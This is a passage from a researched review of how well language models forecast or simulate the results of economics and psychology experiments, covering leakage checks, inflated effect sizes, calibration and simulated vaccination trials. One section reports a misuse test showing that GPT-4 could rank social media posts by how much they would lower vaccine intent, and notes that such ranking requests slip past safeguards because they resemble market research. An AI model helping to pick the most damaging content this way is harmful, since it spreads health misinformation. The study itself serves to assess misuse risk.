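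Another useful control would show GPT-4o only the three statements, without the description of the experiment. The conclusion taken from a real paper may be worded more carefully than the two alternatives that a model made from it, and a reversed sentence can sound odd. If GPT-4o could still pick the true statement, part of the 78% would come from style. The descriptions might also hint at the answer, because Claude wrote them after reading the whole paper, including the results. The researchers checked the descriptions for conclusions and found none, but a hand check is less likely to catch a subtler hint, such as extra detail about the one outcome that turned out to matter.

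There is no human score to compare with either. Nobody asked economists, or members of the public, to choose between the same statements.

Some of the published results used to score the model are themselves wrong. Hullman and colleagues point out that many behavioural studies are too small to give reliable results, and that few papers validating language models against human data take this into account. In some of the 18%, the model may have been right and the published paper wrong. The model could also have been marked correct for agreeing with a chance result. These errors are less likely with large field experiments in top economics journals than with small psychology studies, but they can still occur.

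### Whether the models had already seen the results

To guard against leakage, Chen and colleagues used Claude to prepare the questions and GPT to answer them, so that the model making the predictions had not processed the papers during the study. Some papers could still have been in GPT's training data, so they also compared accuracy by year of publication. The training data for their version of GPT-4o ended in October 2023. If its predictions had depended on memorized results, its accuracy should have fallen on papers published in 2024.

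In the first version of the analysis, accuracy was higher on the 2024 papers than on those from any other year. The researchers attributed this to the small number of papers from 2024 and concluded that there was no sign of severe memorisation. This check is weak because economists commonly circulate working papers and present their results at conferences long before journal publication. A paper dated 2024 may have been online, with its findings in the abstract, well before October 2023. Vivalt dated each study by when any of its results first became public, which is a much better safeguard.

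Among papers from 2000 to 2023, GPT-4o did slightly better on older ones, which is a faint sign of leakage because those papers have had longer to reach textbooks, blogs and other papers. The trend was gradual and could have other causes, such as older experiments testing simpler questions. The study's design can't show how much of the 78% leakage might account for, but leakage can't easily explain the 18%.

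### The evidence that sensitive topics cause the errors

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to experiments that involve ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. They had Claude label the topic of each of the experiments' conclusions by dividing 100 percentage points among gender, ethnicity, social norms, ethical dilemmas, age, socioeconomic status and everything else. Claude also marked each conclusion's tone as positive, negative or neutral. They then used regressions to estimate how accuracy changes with each label while the others stay fixed.

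No topic by itself was significantly related to accuracy in any of the regressions. Some combinations of topic and tone were, so the model's accuracy on ethnicity, for example, seemed to depend on whether the conclusion was positive or negative. But in the regression for the best model, no term involving ethnicity, norms or ethical dilemmas was significant, with or without tone. A joint test of all the terms in that regression gave p = 0.319, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If none of the labels had any bearing on accuracy, a fit at least this good would still occur by chance about 32% of the time. When researchers run several regressions with many terms each, a few terms will usually pass the threshold by luck.

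The topic and tone labels explained little of the variation in accuracy. R², the share of variation explained, ranged from 0.017 to 0.079 across the regressions. Topic could still matter despite a low R², because scores of 0% or 100% are very hard to predict individually. For example, if a model was right on 70% of the conclusions about norms and 80% of the others, and each group made up half the total, that 10-point difference would give an R² of only about 0.013. But the labels can't explain the U, because even the best-fitting regression left more than 92% of the variation unexplained.

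The absence of an effect for topics alone isn't strong evidence either, because of how the researchers set up the regressions. They included all seven topic shares along with a constant, but the shares add up to 100% for every conclusion. Such a regression can't separate the topics' effects unless Claude's arithmetic was slightly off, and then the estimates would be very imprecise. The usual remedy is to leave one topic out and compare the rest with it. The prompt also told Claude to try not to give any topic 0%, so an experiment on electricity prices might receive a few points for ethnicity. Nor did the prompt define a "positive" conclusion, so a fall in crime could count as positive because it is good news or negative because something went down.

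A content filter also removed 306 conclusions from this analysis, nearly a quarter of the total. Such filters usually block sensitive material, so the missing conclusions may include many that the analysis was meant to examine.

The list of difficult topics has also changed. The first version of the paper, which covered 319 experiments, listed gender differences alongside ethnicity and social norms. It reported that GPT-4o was 74% accurate on gender-related conclusions that favoured men and over 87% accurate on those that favoured women. For ethnicity, accuracy was 94% when the conclusion was positive and 80% when it was negative. Both ethnicity figures are above the model's overall accuracy of 76% in that version, so ethnicity does not seem to be a topic on which the model failed. Accuracy on social norms was 74%, two points below the overall figure.

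The first version reports the differences by tone only as simple averages, and the later regression for GPT-4o did not support the pattern. A model that tended to predict good news about minorities and women, perhaps because its developers trained it to avoid prejudice, would produce this pattern. Such a tendency would matter for misuse research, where the true answer is often unpleasant.

Other researchers have repeated the claim without these qualifications, and some have added to it. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review, mentions weaker performance on "gendered, cultural, or identity-based interventions". *Simulating Public Opinion* mentions gender and non-Western contexts, although none of the seven topic labels concerned where an experiment took place. *The AI interviewer* replaces the list with "complex social issues". A reader who saw the claim in all three papers might think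 several studies had confirmed it, but all three cite the same study.

### Observing an experiment and taking part in it

The idea that some topics are especially hard comes from a smaller 2024 study by the same team. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 15 well-cited field experiments from marketing and information systems. In "observer mode", the model chose between three statements about each conclusion, as in the later study, and averaged about 66% accuracy. In "participant mode", it played the people in the experiment, and the researchers checked whether the simulated groups differed in the right direction. The direction was right for an average of 47.9% of each paper's conclusions.

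GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in observer mode already followed a U-shaped distribution. Of the 59 conclusions, it was right at least 90% of the time on 36, at most 10% of the time on 14, and somewhere in between on the other nine.

Chen and colleagues looked for what the papers with low scores had in common. One was about gender diversity in business teams (27%). The other three were about popularity information (0%), chatbots with human touches (32%) and reciprocity (31%), which the researchers grouped as matters of social norms. They chose this grouping after seeing the scores, and only one paper covers each topic. The model scored 75% on another study in their sample, which asked whether women avoid salary negotiations and is as much about gender as the study of business teams.

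The gap between the two modes is weak evidence that simulation is harder than forecasting, because the participant mode was crude. Chen and colleagues ran each version of an experiment only five times, so a simple trial with two versions had ten simulated people. If all ten gave the same answer, there would be no difference between the groups, which would count as a failure whenever the real treatment had an effect. They blamed the instructions. They had used a model to turn each paper's description into a second-person account ("you receive a letter..."), and many details were lost.

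The two modes also failed on different experiments. Observer mode scored 98% on a study of how physical shops drive online sales, 72% on one about tax evasion and 69% on one about going to the gym, while participant mode scored zero on all three. On the chatbot study, participant mode was right about both of the conclusions it could test, while observer mode scored 32%. If this pattern held in a larger sample, it would mean that the two methods draw on different knowledge, and researchers could learn something by running both and comparing the results.

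To check for leakage, the researchers added five papers from 2024 after confirming that no preprint had been public before the model's training data ended, a stricter check than the one in the later study. On these papers, participant mode scored 66.7% and observer mode 60.2%, reversing their earlier order. Participant mode had only 14 testable conclusions, so neither ordering is strong evidence that one mode is better. The results by topic were also unexpected. In observer mode, GPT-4 Turbo was right every time about all four conclusions of a study of discrimination, but averaged 21% and 10% accuracy on two studies of charitable giving.

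### Simulated participants on sensitive topics

Research in which the models played the participants gives better evidence about topics. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) re-ran 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They chose experiments that used written scenarios, in which human participants also have to imagine themselves in a situation. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects and 46 to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

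Replication rates were significantly lower for studies that involved race, gender or ethics. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to the safeguards that companies build into their models. This explanation is plausible, because an experiment on prejudice needs some participants who will act on it, and a model that has learned never to discriminate won't simulate them under any persona.

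This finding involves a different task from the one Chen and colleagues studied, so it does not confirm their conclusion about field experiments. A model that refuses to discriminate while playing an employer may still be able to predict that employers discriminate. Safety training could also make a model less likely to pick an unpleasant statement from a list, but the field-experiment data provide little evidence of this. For studies of manipulation and fraud, the finding about simulation is the more worrying of the two, because such studies need simulated people who sometimes behave selfishly or foolishly.

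Cui and colleagues also found that the models produced effects about two to three times as large as the human ones. When the original experiment had found no significant effect, the models still produced one in 68 to 83% of cases. This casts doubt on the headline replication rate, which is about the same. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because a replication must also match the direction of the original effect, while a significant effect in place of a null result can go either way. Even so, an experimenter who saw only the simulated result would have a hard time telling whether there was a real effect.

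Much of the exaggeration probably occurs because the simulated answers vary too little. Suppose a treatment moves the average by 5 points among both people and simulated participants. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect is 0.25 SD. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 8, the same 5 points become 0.63 SD, two and a half times as much. Low spread also makes small differences statistically significant, so a slight quirk in how a model responds to two versions of a scenario can be mistaken for a real effect. Li offers a similar explanation, that human minds wander while repeated calls to one model remain essentially the same. The researchers also suggest that cleaner data may reveal effects that noisy human samples missed. That could be true of some of the original null results, but it probably doesn't fully explain a rate as high as 68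 to 83%.

### Rating a norm and predicting what people do

Language models do very well when asked about social norms directly, which suggests that their grasp of norms is not weak. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had judged 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and they asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

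GPT-4.5's estimates missed the true average by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers, to match the scale people used, it still beat 553 of them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each beat at least 96% of the people with their estimates rounded the same way.

The comparison favoured the models because they had to estimate the average opinion, while the people gave their own. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a judgement of appropriateness is largely a report of what one's society thinks. That is partly true, but some people hold unusual views and know that they do.

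The spread of individual ratings gives a rough estimate of GPT-4.5's advantage. About 40 people rated each scenario, and the typical uncertainty in the average was 0.32 points, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 multiplied by the square root of 40). Someone who answered honestly would therefore differ from the average by about 1.6 points, even if they knew exactly what everyone else thought. The average of five or six people's ratings would have an error close to GPT-4.5's. Matching a group of that size is a good result for a model, but it is less striking than beating all 555 people.

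The models made some of the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43, probably because people were thinking of hymn books and prayers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated it too low. Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Consulting several models should therefore help more than asking one model 20 times, but it won't remove the errors they share.

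This is consistent with poor forecasts of experiments on norms, because those experiments measure how much an intervention changes behavior. People often break rules they sincerely endorse, and how often they do so depends on cost, habit and who is watching, none of which is included in an appropriateness rating. The rating also doesn't measure change. Nearly everyone might agree that dropping litter is wrong, whether or not their street has a new sign, so their agreement can't be used to predict how much the sign would reduce litter.

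The same goes for the Riyadh study of married men. A model that was good at rating norms might have correctly rated support among the men for women working outside the home as high. To forecast the experiment, it would also have had to predict how many more men would sign their wives up for the job service once they learned that other men agreed with them.

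## Forecasts of survey experiments and newly registered trials

The strongest evidence for using language models in place of human participants comes from two studies published in 2026. In one, GPT-4 simulated the participants in American survey experiments. In the other, newer models forecast the results of economics studies released after their training data ended. Both studies controlled for leakage and compared predicted effect sizes with real ones.

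### Seventy survey experiments

Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard, and colleagues published the first study in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. All the experiments had nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers had filed their plans in advance.

The procedure was much like the one in the sugar-tax example. GPT-4 estimated how each persona would answer, and the predicted effect was the difference between the arms' average answers. This is simulation rather than forecasting, although the researchers call the results predictions.

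The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by the same team (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reports a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in a slightly different version of the archive. With that correlation, a straight line through the predictions would account for about 72% of the variation in real effects (0.85 squared). GPT-4 did about as well as pooled human forecasts.

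To check for leakage, the researchers separately analyzed studies not yet published or posted at GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation for these studies was 0.90 in the working paper, slightly higher than for the whole archive, and it remained high in the *Nature* version.

Easy comparisons can account for part of a high correlation. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 forecast 24 known but unpublished effects from a study of anger at work. The study's 7,665 participants, in 23 countries, watched or read about a man or a woman who reacted to an incident either angrily or not, then rated that person on six traits, such as warmth and dominance. GPT-4's averaged forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for 119 researchers.

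The researchers had expected people to judge angry women more harshly than angry men, but the study found no reliable bias of that kind. This barely lowered their score, because most of the variation was between traits. Anger affects how dominant someone seems very differently from how warm they seem, and a forecaster who knows this will get a high correlation even if they are wrong about gender. Lippert and colleagues point out that the same applies to GPT-4, so its correlation of 0.89 is weak evidence about whether it understood the gender part of the study.

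### The right order and the wrong sizes

Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* study, says GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This is compatible with a correlation of 0.85, because correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the results, and doubling every prediction doesn't change that. The next table gives invented figures for five messages in favour of the sugar tax, in points of added support.

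| Message | Real effect | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Correlation with real effects | | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Average miss | | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Forecaster A is more useful to a campaigner who wants the best message, but an official who wants to know whether any message is worth its cost would do better with forecaster B, whose average error is less than half as large. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking human forecasts, and shrinking A's by the right factor would make them perfect. However, the factor that fits an archive of past surveys may not fit a new topic.

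In the anger study, some human forecasts also correlated closely with the results but had large errors. Lippert and colleagues recruited forecasters from a university's volunteer pool as well as researchers. One volunteer group's averaged forecasts correlated with the results at 0.92, higher than the researchers' 0.87, but their average squared error was 0.13, compared with the researchers' 0.02.

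Inflated effect sizes can also lead researchers to recruit too few people if they use simulations as pilot studies, as is often suggested. Suppose a simulation predicts an effect of 0.2 SD. By the usual formula, a researcher needs about 390 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect is half as large, that chance falls to about 29%, and getting back to 80% would take about 1,570 people per arm.

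Some researchers propose using language models only to rank treatments, since the ranking holds even when the models overestimate the effects. Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are less precise than they look. A model may reliably tell a strong message from a useless one but be unable to rank the three best. Only human data can show how small a difference the model can detect on a given subject.

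The problem persists in newer models. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had frontier models simulate the participants in social science experiments, and compared 25 effects from eight studies with the human ones. The average error ranged from 1.25 to 3.9 SD depending on the model, far larger than most real effects. The likely cause is that simulated answers vary too little, which probably also inflated the effects in the replications by Cui and colleagues.

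Ye and colleagues trained their own model, Chiron, to reproduce the spread of human responses as well as their averages. Its average error was 0.22 SD, and across a wider set of held-out experiments it predicted the direction of the effect correctly about 90% of the time. This suggests that much of the inflation comes from how developers train chatbots, and that training on human data can remove a good part of it. An error of 0.22 SD would still be too large to judge an ordinary message or nudge.

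### Megastudies and behaviour

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they had in the survey archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

One likely reason is that the treatments in a megastudy all aim at the same outcome, so their effects lie close together. If a forecaster's predictions typically miss by 1 point in either direction, their correlation with the true effects will be about 0.95 when those effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, but only about 0.45 when the standard deviation is half a point. GPT-4 may therefore have predicted each effect just as accurately despite the lower correlation, but it is less useful for choosing between similar options, which is what a campaign or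 a government usually needs.

Another possible reason is that some experiments measure what people do. In the climate experiment described earlier, Li and Ji's three small models were off by 15 to 18 points out of 100 when predicting individual answers about belief and policy support, and by 41 to 43 points when predicting climate-friendly action. Their errors on treatment effects were also largest for action.

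Li and Ji then edited the messages to test what the models' predictions depended on. When they reversed the argument of a message about scientific consensus, the predicted effect on belief fell by about 4.5 points, as expected. The predicted effect on action fell by only 1.3 points, and it rose by 3.5 when they merely removed the message's persuasive force. The models' predictions of opinions seemed to depend on what the message said, but their predictions of behaviour did not do so consistently. These were weak models, and a current one might do better. Still, accuracy on survey questions is poor evidence that a simulated participant will click, pay or turn up as a person would.

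### Differences between groups, and harmful messages

Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 predicted some groups of Americans better than others. Bickley reports that it did broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. This test compares accuracy by participants' demographics, not by topic, so it can't show whether the model does worse when an experiment is about race.

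The team also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley explains, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set. Most safeguards detect requests to produce harmful material, but a request to estimate how readers would respond to a post looks like ordinary market research.

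GPT-4's inflated effect sizes would not stop someone from using it to choose the most harmful of 50 posts to spread, because that requires only the ranking, which GPT-4 was good at. The same ability could help researchers who study harmful persuasion screen messages without showing them to anyone. To estimate how much harm a message would do, they would also need accurate effect sizes.

### Testing models on results they cannot have seen

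The check on unpublished studies worked for GPT-4 because its training data ended early. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports Hewitt's view that newer models are harder to vet because their training data includes more recent studies and some models search the web while they answer. Hewitt suggested that researchers might need an archive of studies that have never been online.

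A result can become known long before its official date, so choosing recent publications isn't enough to rule out recall. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, demonstrated this with four current models that had to predict whether each of 675 cancer trials would run to completion. Fezzi removed each trial's title and registration number and asked the models to identify the trial from its design. They gave the exact registration number for 43 to 69% of the trials, and did nearly as well on those whose results first appeared in the registry in 2025 or later.

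Fezzi then tested GPT-5.5 on 136 trials whose outcomes became final after its training data ended. The accuracy score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 on the new trials, down from 0.84 on the older ones. The new trials may have been harder, so leakage need not explain the whole drop. But testing only on the older trials would have made the model look much better at predicting the future than it was.

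Fezzi also found leakage in the questions themselves. For a trial that stopped early, the registry's enrollment figure is the number of patients enrolled before it stopped, so a figure that looks like part of the trial's design partly reveals its outcome.

### How Vivalt built the test

Vivalt designed the second major study to address these problems. It used the descriptions that researchers file in public registries before or during a study, mostly in the American Economic Association's registry. Vivalt looked for registered studies whose first public findings appeared in 2026 and excluded any whose results had been disclosed earlier, even in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or press coverage. This left 39 papers, 37 of which reported randomised experiments.

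Claude Opus 5 then wrote forecasting questions from the registrations, without access to the papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. One question was how much a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something. Most of the resulting 14,103 questions had no clear counterpart among the published results, and 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained after further checks. The forecasts were hidden during the checks on whether a question matched a result.

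The forecasting models had no web access, and each was tested only on papers released after its training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026. The models were also asked whether they recalled any of the results. They reported recalling none from the papers in the study, but did recognise some from papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so the question could detect at least some leakage.

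Vivalt added a check that doesn't rely on the models' own reports. If a model had seen some of the results, its forecasts for those papers should be unusually accurate. Vivalt removed up to half of the papers for each model, starting with the ones it had forecast best. The remaining forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect in the other papers as the prediction.

### How close the forecasts came

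GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (SD), or about one point on a 0–100 scale where people's answers have an SD of 20. Their average error was 0.098 SD. Always forecasting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 SD and an average error of 0.122 SD.

The study's main measure is mean squared error, which squares each miss before averaging, so large misses count for much more. The table gives it for the 21 most recent papers, weighted equally. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss a published estimate slightly, because the estimate comes from a limited number of people. The last column uses the 19 papers for which Vivalt could subtract this sampling error.

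| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Always predicting zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was a little over half that of always predicting zero. This comparison matters because the earlier analysis by Shao and colleagues showed how often predicting zero looks accurate. The square roots of these errors, in standard deviations, are about 0.15 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.20 for always predicting zero, so the improvement is smaller than the median suggests. The newer models had similar scores, and only GPT-5.1 was clearly worse.

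The median and the squared error give different impressions because a few papers account for much of the squared error. If nine of ten forecasts miss by 0.05 SD and one misses by 0.40, the median miss is 0.05, but the mean squared error is 0.018, and the one large miss contributes 88% of it. A few of the real treatments worked far better than the rest. Still, the result doesn't depend on any single paper, since GPT-6 Astra's squared error stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when Vivalt left out one paper at a time.

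Two papers, an experiment with newspaper subscriptions in Brazil and an audit of nursing-home admissions, supply 594 of the 862 questions. Both registrations included findings from a pilot study, which the models could use. Excluding every paper that supplied pilot findings leaves 251 questions from 18 papers. On those, GPT-6 Astra's error is 0.023, compared with 0.044 for always predicting zero, so the pilot findings don't explain the model's advantage. But the evidence for that advantage comes from only about 20 papers, and the questions are not all independent tests.

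Vivalt did not ask people to forecast the same results. The nearest substitute comes from older trials of development programmes, where Vivalt predicted one trial's result from the other trials of the same programme. Those trials had larger effects, and after rescaling them to match, the squared error was 0.035. GPT-6 Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.116). A forecast made from a written plan would still be useful if it came close to one made from several earlier trials of the same programme.

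GPT-6 Astra also exaggerated less than GPT-4 had. For every additional 1 SD in its forecasts, real effects rose by 0.86 SD on average. Simulated effects twice as large as the real ones would give a figure of about 0.5. The 0.86 estimate weights every question equally, so the two large papers have a lot of influence on it. Better models may explain only part of the improvement, because the method also changed. Vivalt asked the model directly for the size of the effect, and the frontier models that Ye and colleagues tested still produced greatly inflated effects when they played the participants. On this evidence, a researcher who wants to know the average effect should ask the model for it instead of having it play the participants.

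### Whether the models know when they are likely to be wrong

Asking GPT-4o the same question repeatedly did little to show when it was wrong about published field experiments, and this would be just as true of the newer models. When Vivalt ran the same requests twice, the two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97.

Vivalt asked each model for a single number and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its forecast. The published effect should fall inside that range 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it fell inside 74.7 to 82.9% of the time. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, and its ranges contained the published effect 65.3% of the time.

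The models' errors were larger, on average, where their ranges were wider, so the width of a range helps tell good forecasts from bad ones. A forecaster could also achieve 80% coverage by giving the same wide range for every study, but their widths would not distinguish between forecasts. Researchers could use the models' ranges to decide which questions most need human participants, and Vivalt recommends concentrating on topics where the forecasts are uncertain.

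The ranges also help identify treatments that might be rare large successes, including some with a modest expected effect but a wide range. Picking the top tenth of treatments by their 90th percentile instead of their average forecast would change between 21 and 40% of the choices, depending on the model and the sample. For a study of harmful persuasion, the upper end of the range may be more relevant than the average. However, it partly reflects noise in small studies, so a high upper end doesn't always mean that a large true effect is likely.

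### What this changes about the older failures

The new results show that models can do more than recall famous findings or guess that treatments work. The results also extend well beyond survey questions to experiments in ordinary settings, including trials of tax appeals, job-search support and electricity use. It would be wrong to cite GPT-4o's 78% as the limit of what language models can forecast.

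But the two tests measure different things. GPT-4o had to pick the correct direction, while Vivalt measured how far each forecast was from the result. If a model predicts a rise of 0.03 SD and the study finds a fall of 0.02 SD, the error is only 0.05 SD, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra's median, but the same answer would be wrong on a multiple-choice test. So when effects are close to zero, a model can have a small median error and still get the direction wrong many times. The sample also included relatively few harmful effects, so it offers limited evidence on whether models can predict that a well-meant treatment will backfire.

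The selection of studies may also make the models look more accurate than they are. Vivalt chose registrations with detailed descriptions, and studies with longer descriptions tended to be easier to forecast. About nine in ten of the original questions were dropped, many because the paper reported no matching result. Errors are likely to be larger for studies with vague plans or main outcomes that are never published.

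Neither study shows whether current models still fail on studies of ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Ashokkumar and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4, which is long out of date. Vivalt reports errors for each paper but not for each topic, and 36 papers would be too few to compare many topics.

Vivalt's sample includes some sensitive subjects, but the registrations for two of the most relevant studies gave the models earlier results. The nursing-home registration listed racial gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from the pilot, and the registration for a study of prejudice and contact between groups quoted effects from earlier research on discrimination. A model that forecasts a racial gap after reading the pilot's figures might not have predicted one without them. We therefore don't know whether the newer models have overcome these weaknesses, or whether topic caused the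 errors in the first place. A direct test would need new experiments on these subjects, registered without pilot results, and enough of them to compare with experiments on other topics.

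## Simulating two vaccination trials and correcting the results with human data

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate every participant in two field experiments that tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. A model can forecast a trial's average effect from its registered plan without simulating participants, but simulating them let the researchers compare each person's simulated behaviour with official vaccination records. They also tested whether simulated data become useful once corrected with a smaller set of human data.

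### The trials and the training

In mid-2021, the Swedish trial randomly assigned 8,286 adults aged 18 to 49 to a control group or one of five treatments. One treatment was a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. Three were nudges, such as an information quiz, and the fifth left out reminders. The outcome was whether people got their first dose within 30 days of becoming eligible.

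The Ghanaian trial randomised whole villages. In February 2022, participants watched one of four 45-second videos: a placebo, a health message, an offer of about $3 for getting vaccinated within six weeks, or the same offer for about $10. The researchers could verify the vaccination status of 3,075 people in 234 villages.

Batistoni and colleagues divided each trial into three parts:

- The pilot sample (20%) supplied real outcomes for training, much as a small trial run would.
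- The labelled sample (20%) supplied real outcomes for correcting the models' predictions later. "Labelled" means that the researcher knows the person's outcome.
- The held-out sample (60%) served to score the models, which never saw its outcomes.

In Ghana, each village went wholly into one part.

The researchers used GPT-4o and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The four were a small and a large version of both OLMo 2 and Qwen3. The largest of these four had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each participant, the researchers gave each model a description of the setting, the person and the treatment, and the model output a probability that the person would get vaccinated.

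The researchers applied four training protocols to each of the four open-weight models. In the first, they used the released model unchanged. In the second, they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. In the third, they fine-tuned it on the pilot sample alone, and in the fourth, on those 87,680 records and then the pilot sample. They used GPT-4o only as released.

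### Failures without pilot data

As released, the open-weight models misjudged group vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points in Sweden and 57 in Ghana. GPT-4o was off by 10 to 16 points in Sweden and 47 to 72 points in Ghana. Training on related studies removed the largest errors, but some Swedish rates were still off by up to 57 points.

The estimated treatment effects were also erratic. The table shows each model's estimate of how much the Swedish payment raised vaccination, in percentage points. The true increase in the held-out sample was 4.7 points.

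| Model | Released | Related studies | Pilot | Related studies, then pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, small | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| OLMo 2, large | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3, small | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3, large | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | | | |

After training on related studies, the four models disagreed about whether a $24 payment would persuade nearly half of the people to get vaccinated or put some off. The models had become far too sensitive to the text describing the treatment. For three of the four, its wording accounted for 61 to 72% of the variation in their predictions, whereas treatment accounted for 0.2% of the variation in who got vaccinated among the real participants.

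The related studies were poor training material on this point because only two of them paired a cash incentive with observed behaviour. One showed a 1-point rise, and the other appeared to show a 14-point fall because of a labelling mistake that the researchers found after the runs. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on past experiments in general. Batistoni and colleagues suggest a different kind of collection, describing many interventions and the size of their effects.

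GPT-4o's estimate of 4.2 points matches the published result of the Swedish trial, but the result came out before the model was trained, so it may have leaked into the training data. The larger Qwen3 model did well in Ghana, where leakage is also possible. Neither developer publishes its training data. OLMo 2's training data is public and includes the Swedish paper, yet neither OLMo 2 model, as released, reproduced the result. A model can evidently train on a paper without being able to use its findings in a simulation.

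### After training on the pilot

Pilot training corrected most of the predicted vaccination rates, leaving more than 80% of them in each trial within sampling error of the held-out rates. But the pilot's own rates predicted the held-out rates about as well, falling within sampling error for 83% of the Swedish groups and 75% of the Ghanaian ones.

The estimated effects were also close to the pilot's. In the Swedish pilot, the vaccination rate was 1.6 percentage points higher with the payment than without it, and the models trained on the pilot data estimated the effect at 1.6 to 2.8 points. The pilot had understated the effect by chance, so the models' estimates were too low as well.

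The pilot was even more misleading in Ghana. The larger payment appeared to reduce vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, but it raised vaccination by 11.2 points in the held-out sample. The smaller payment's estimated effect was 22.4 points in the pilot and 13.3 in the held-out sample. The prompts named each participant's village, and the models trained on the pilot largely learned which villages had high vaccination rates. This was of little use in villages they had not seen, where their estimates for the smaller payment shrank to between 1.8 and 6.6 points.

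The next table compares the typical error of several forecasts across all the treatments in each trial. Each figure is a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| No effect from any treatment | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Models trained on the pilot | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
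| Models trained on related studies, then the pilot | 1.3 to 3.3 | 3.8 to 8.3 |
| Error that chance alone could produce | up to 3.5 | up to 14.3 |

The last row shows how far off even a forecaster who knew the true effects could be, because the held-out effects are themselves estimates. Every model trained on the pilot did at least that well, and so did a forecast of no effect. The trials therefore can't show whether a model has learned anything about the treatments.

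The Ghanaian benchmark is particularly unreliable. The larger payment raised vaccination by about 11 points in the held-out villages, but the effect falls to about zero when the labelled villages are included. A forecast of either 11 points or zero could therefore look right, depending on which villages are counted.

### Reproducing behaviour and predicting a change

As in the sugar-tax example, predictions can be close in every group and still miss the effect, because an error that is small relative to a rate can be large relative to an effect. The Swedish pilot had 1,657 people, or about 276 per group if the groups were equal. If the true rate is 70%, the observed rate in a group of that size will typically differ from it by about 2.8 points, and the difference between two such groups will typically be off by about 3.9 points. Predicting 67% instead of 70% is a small error for a rate, but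 an error of 3.9 points is almost as large as the 4.7-point effect.

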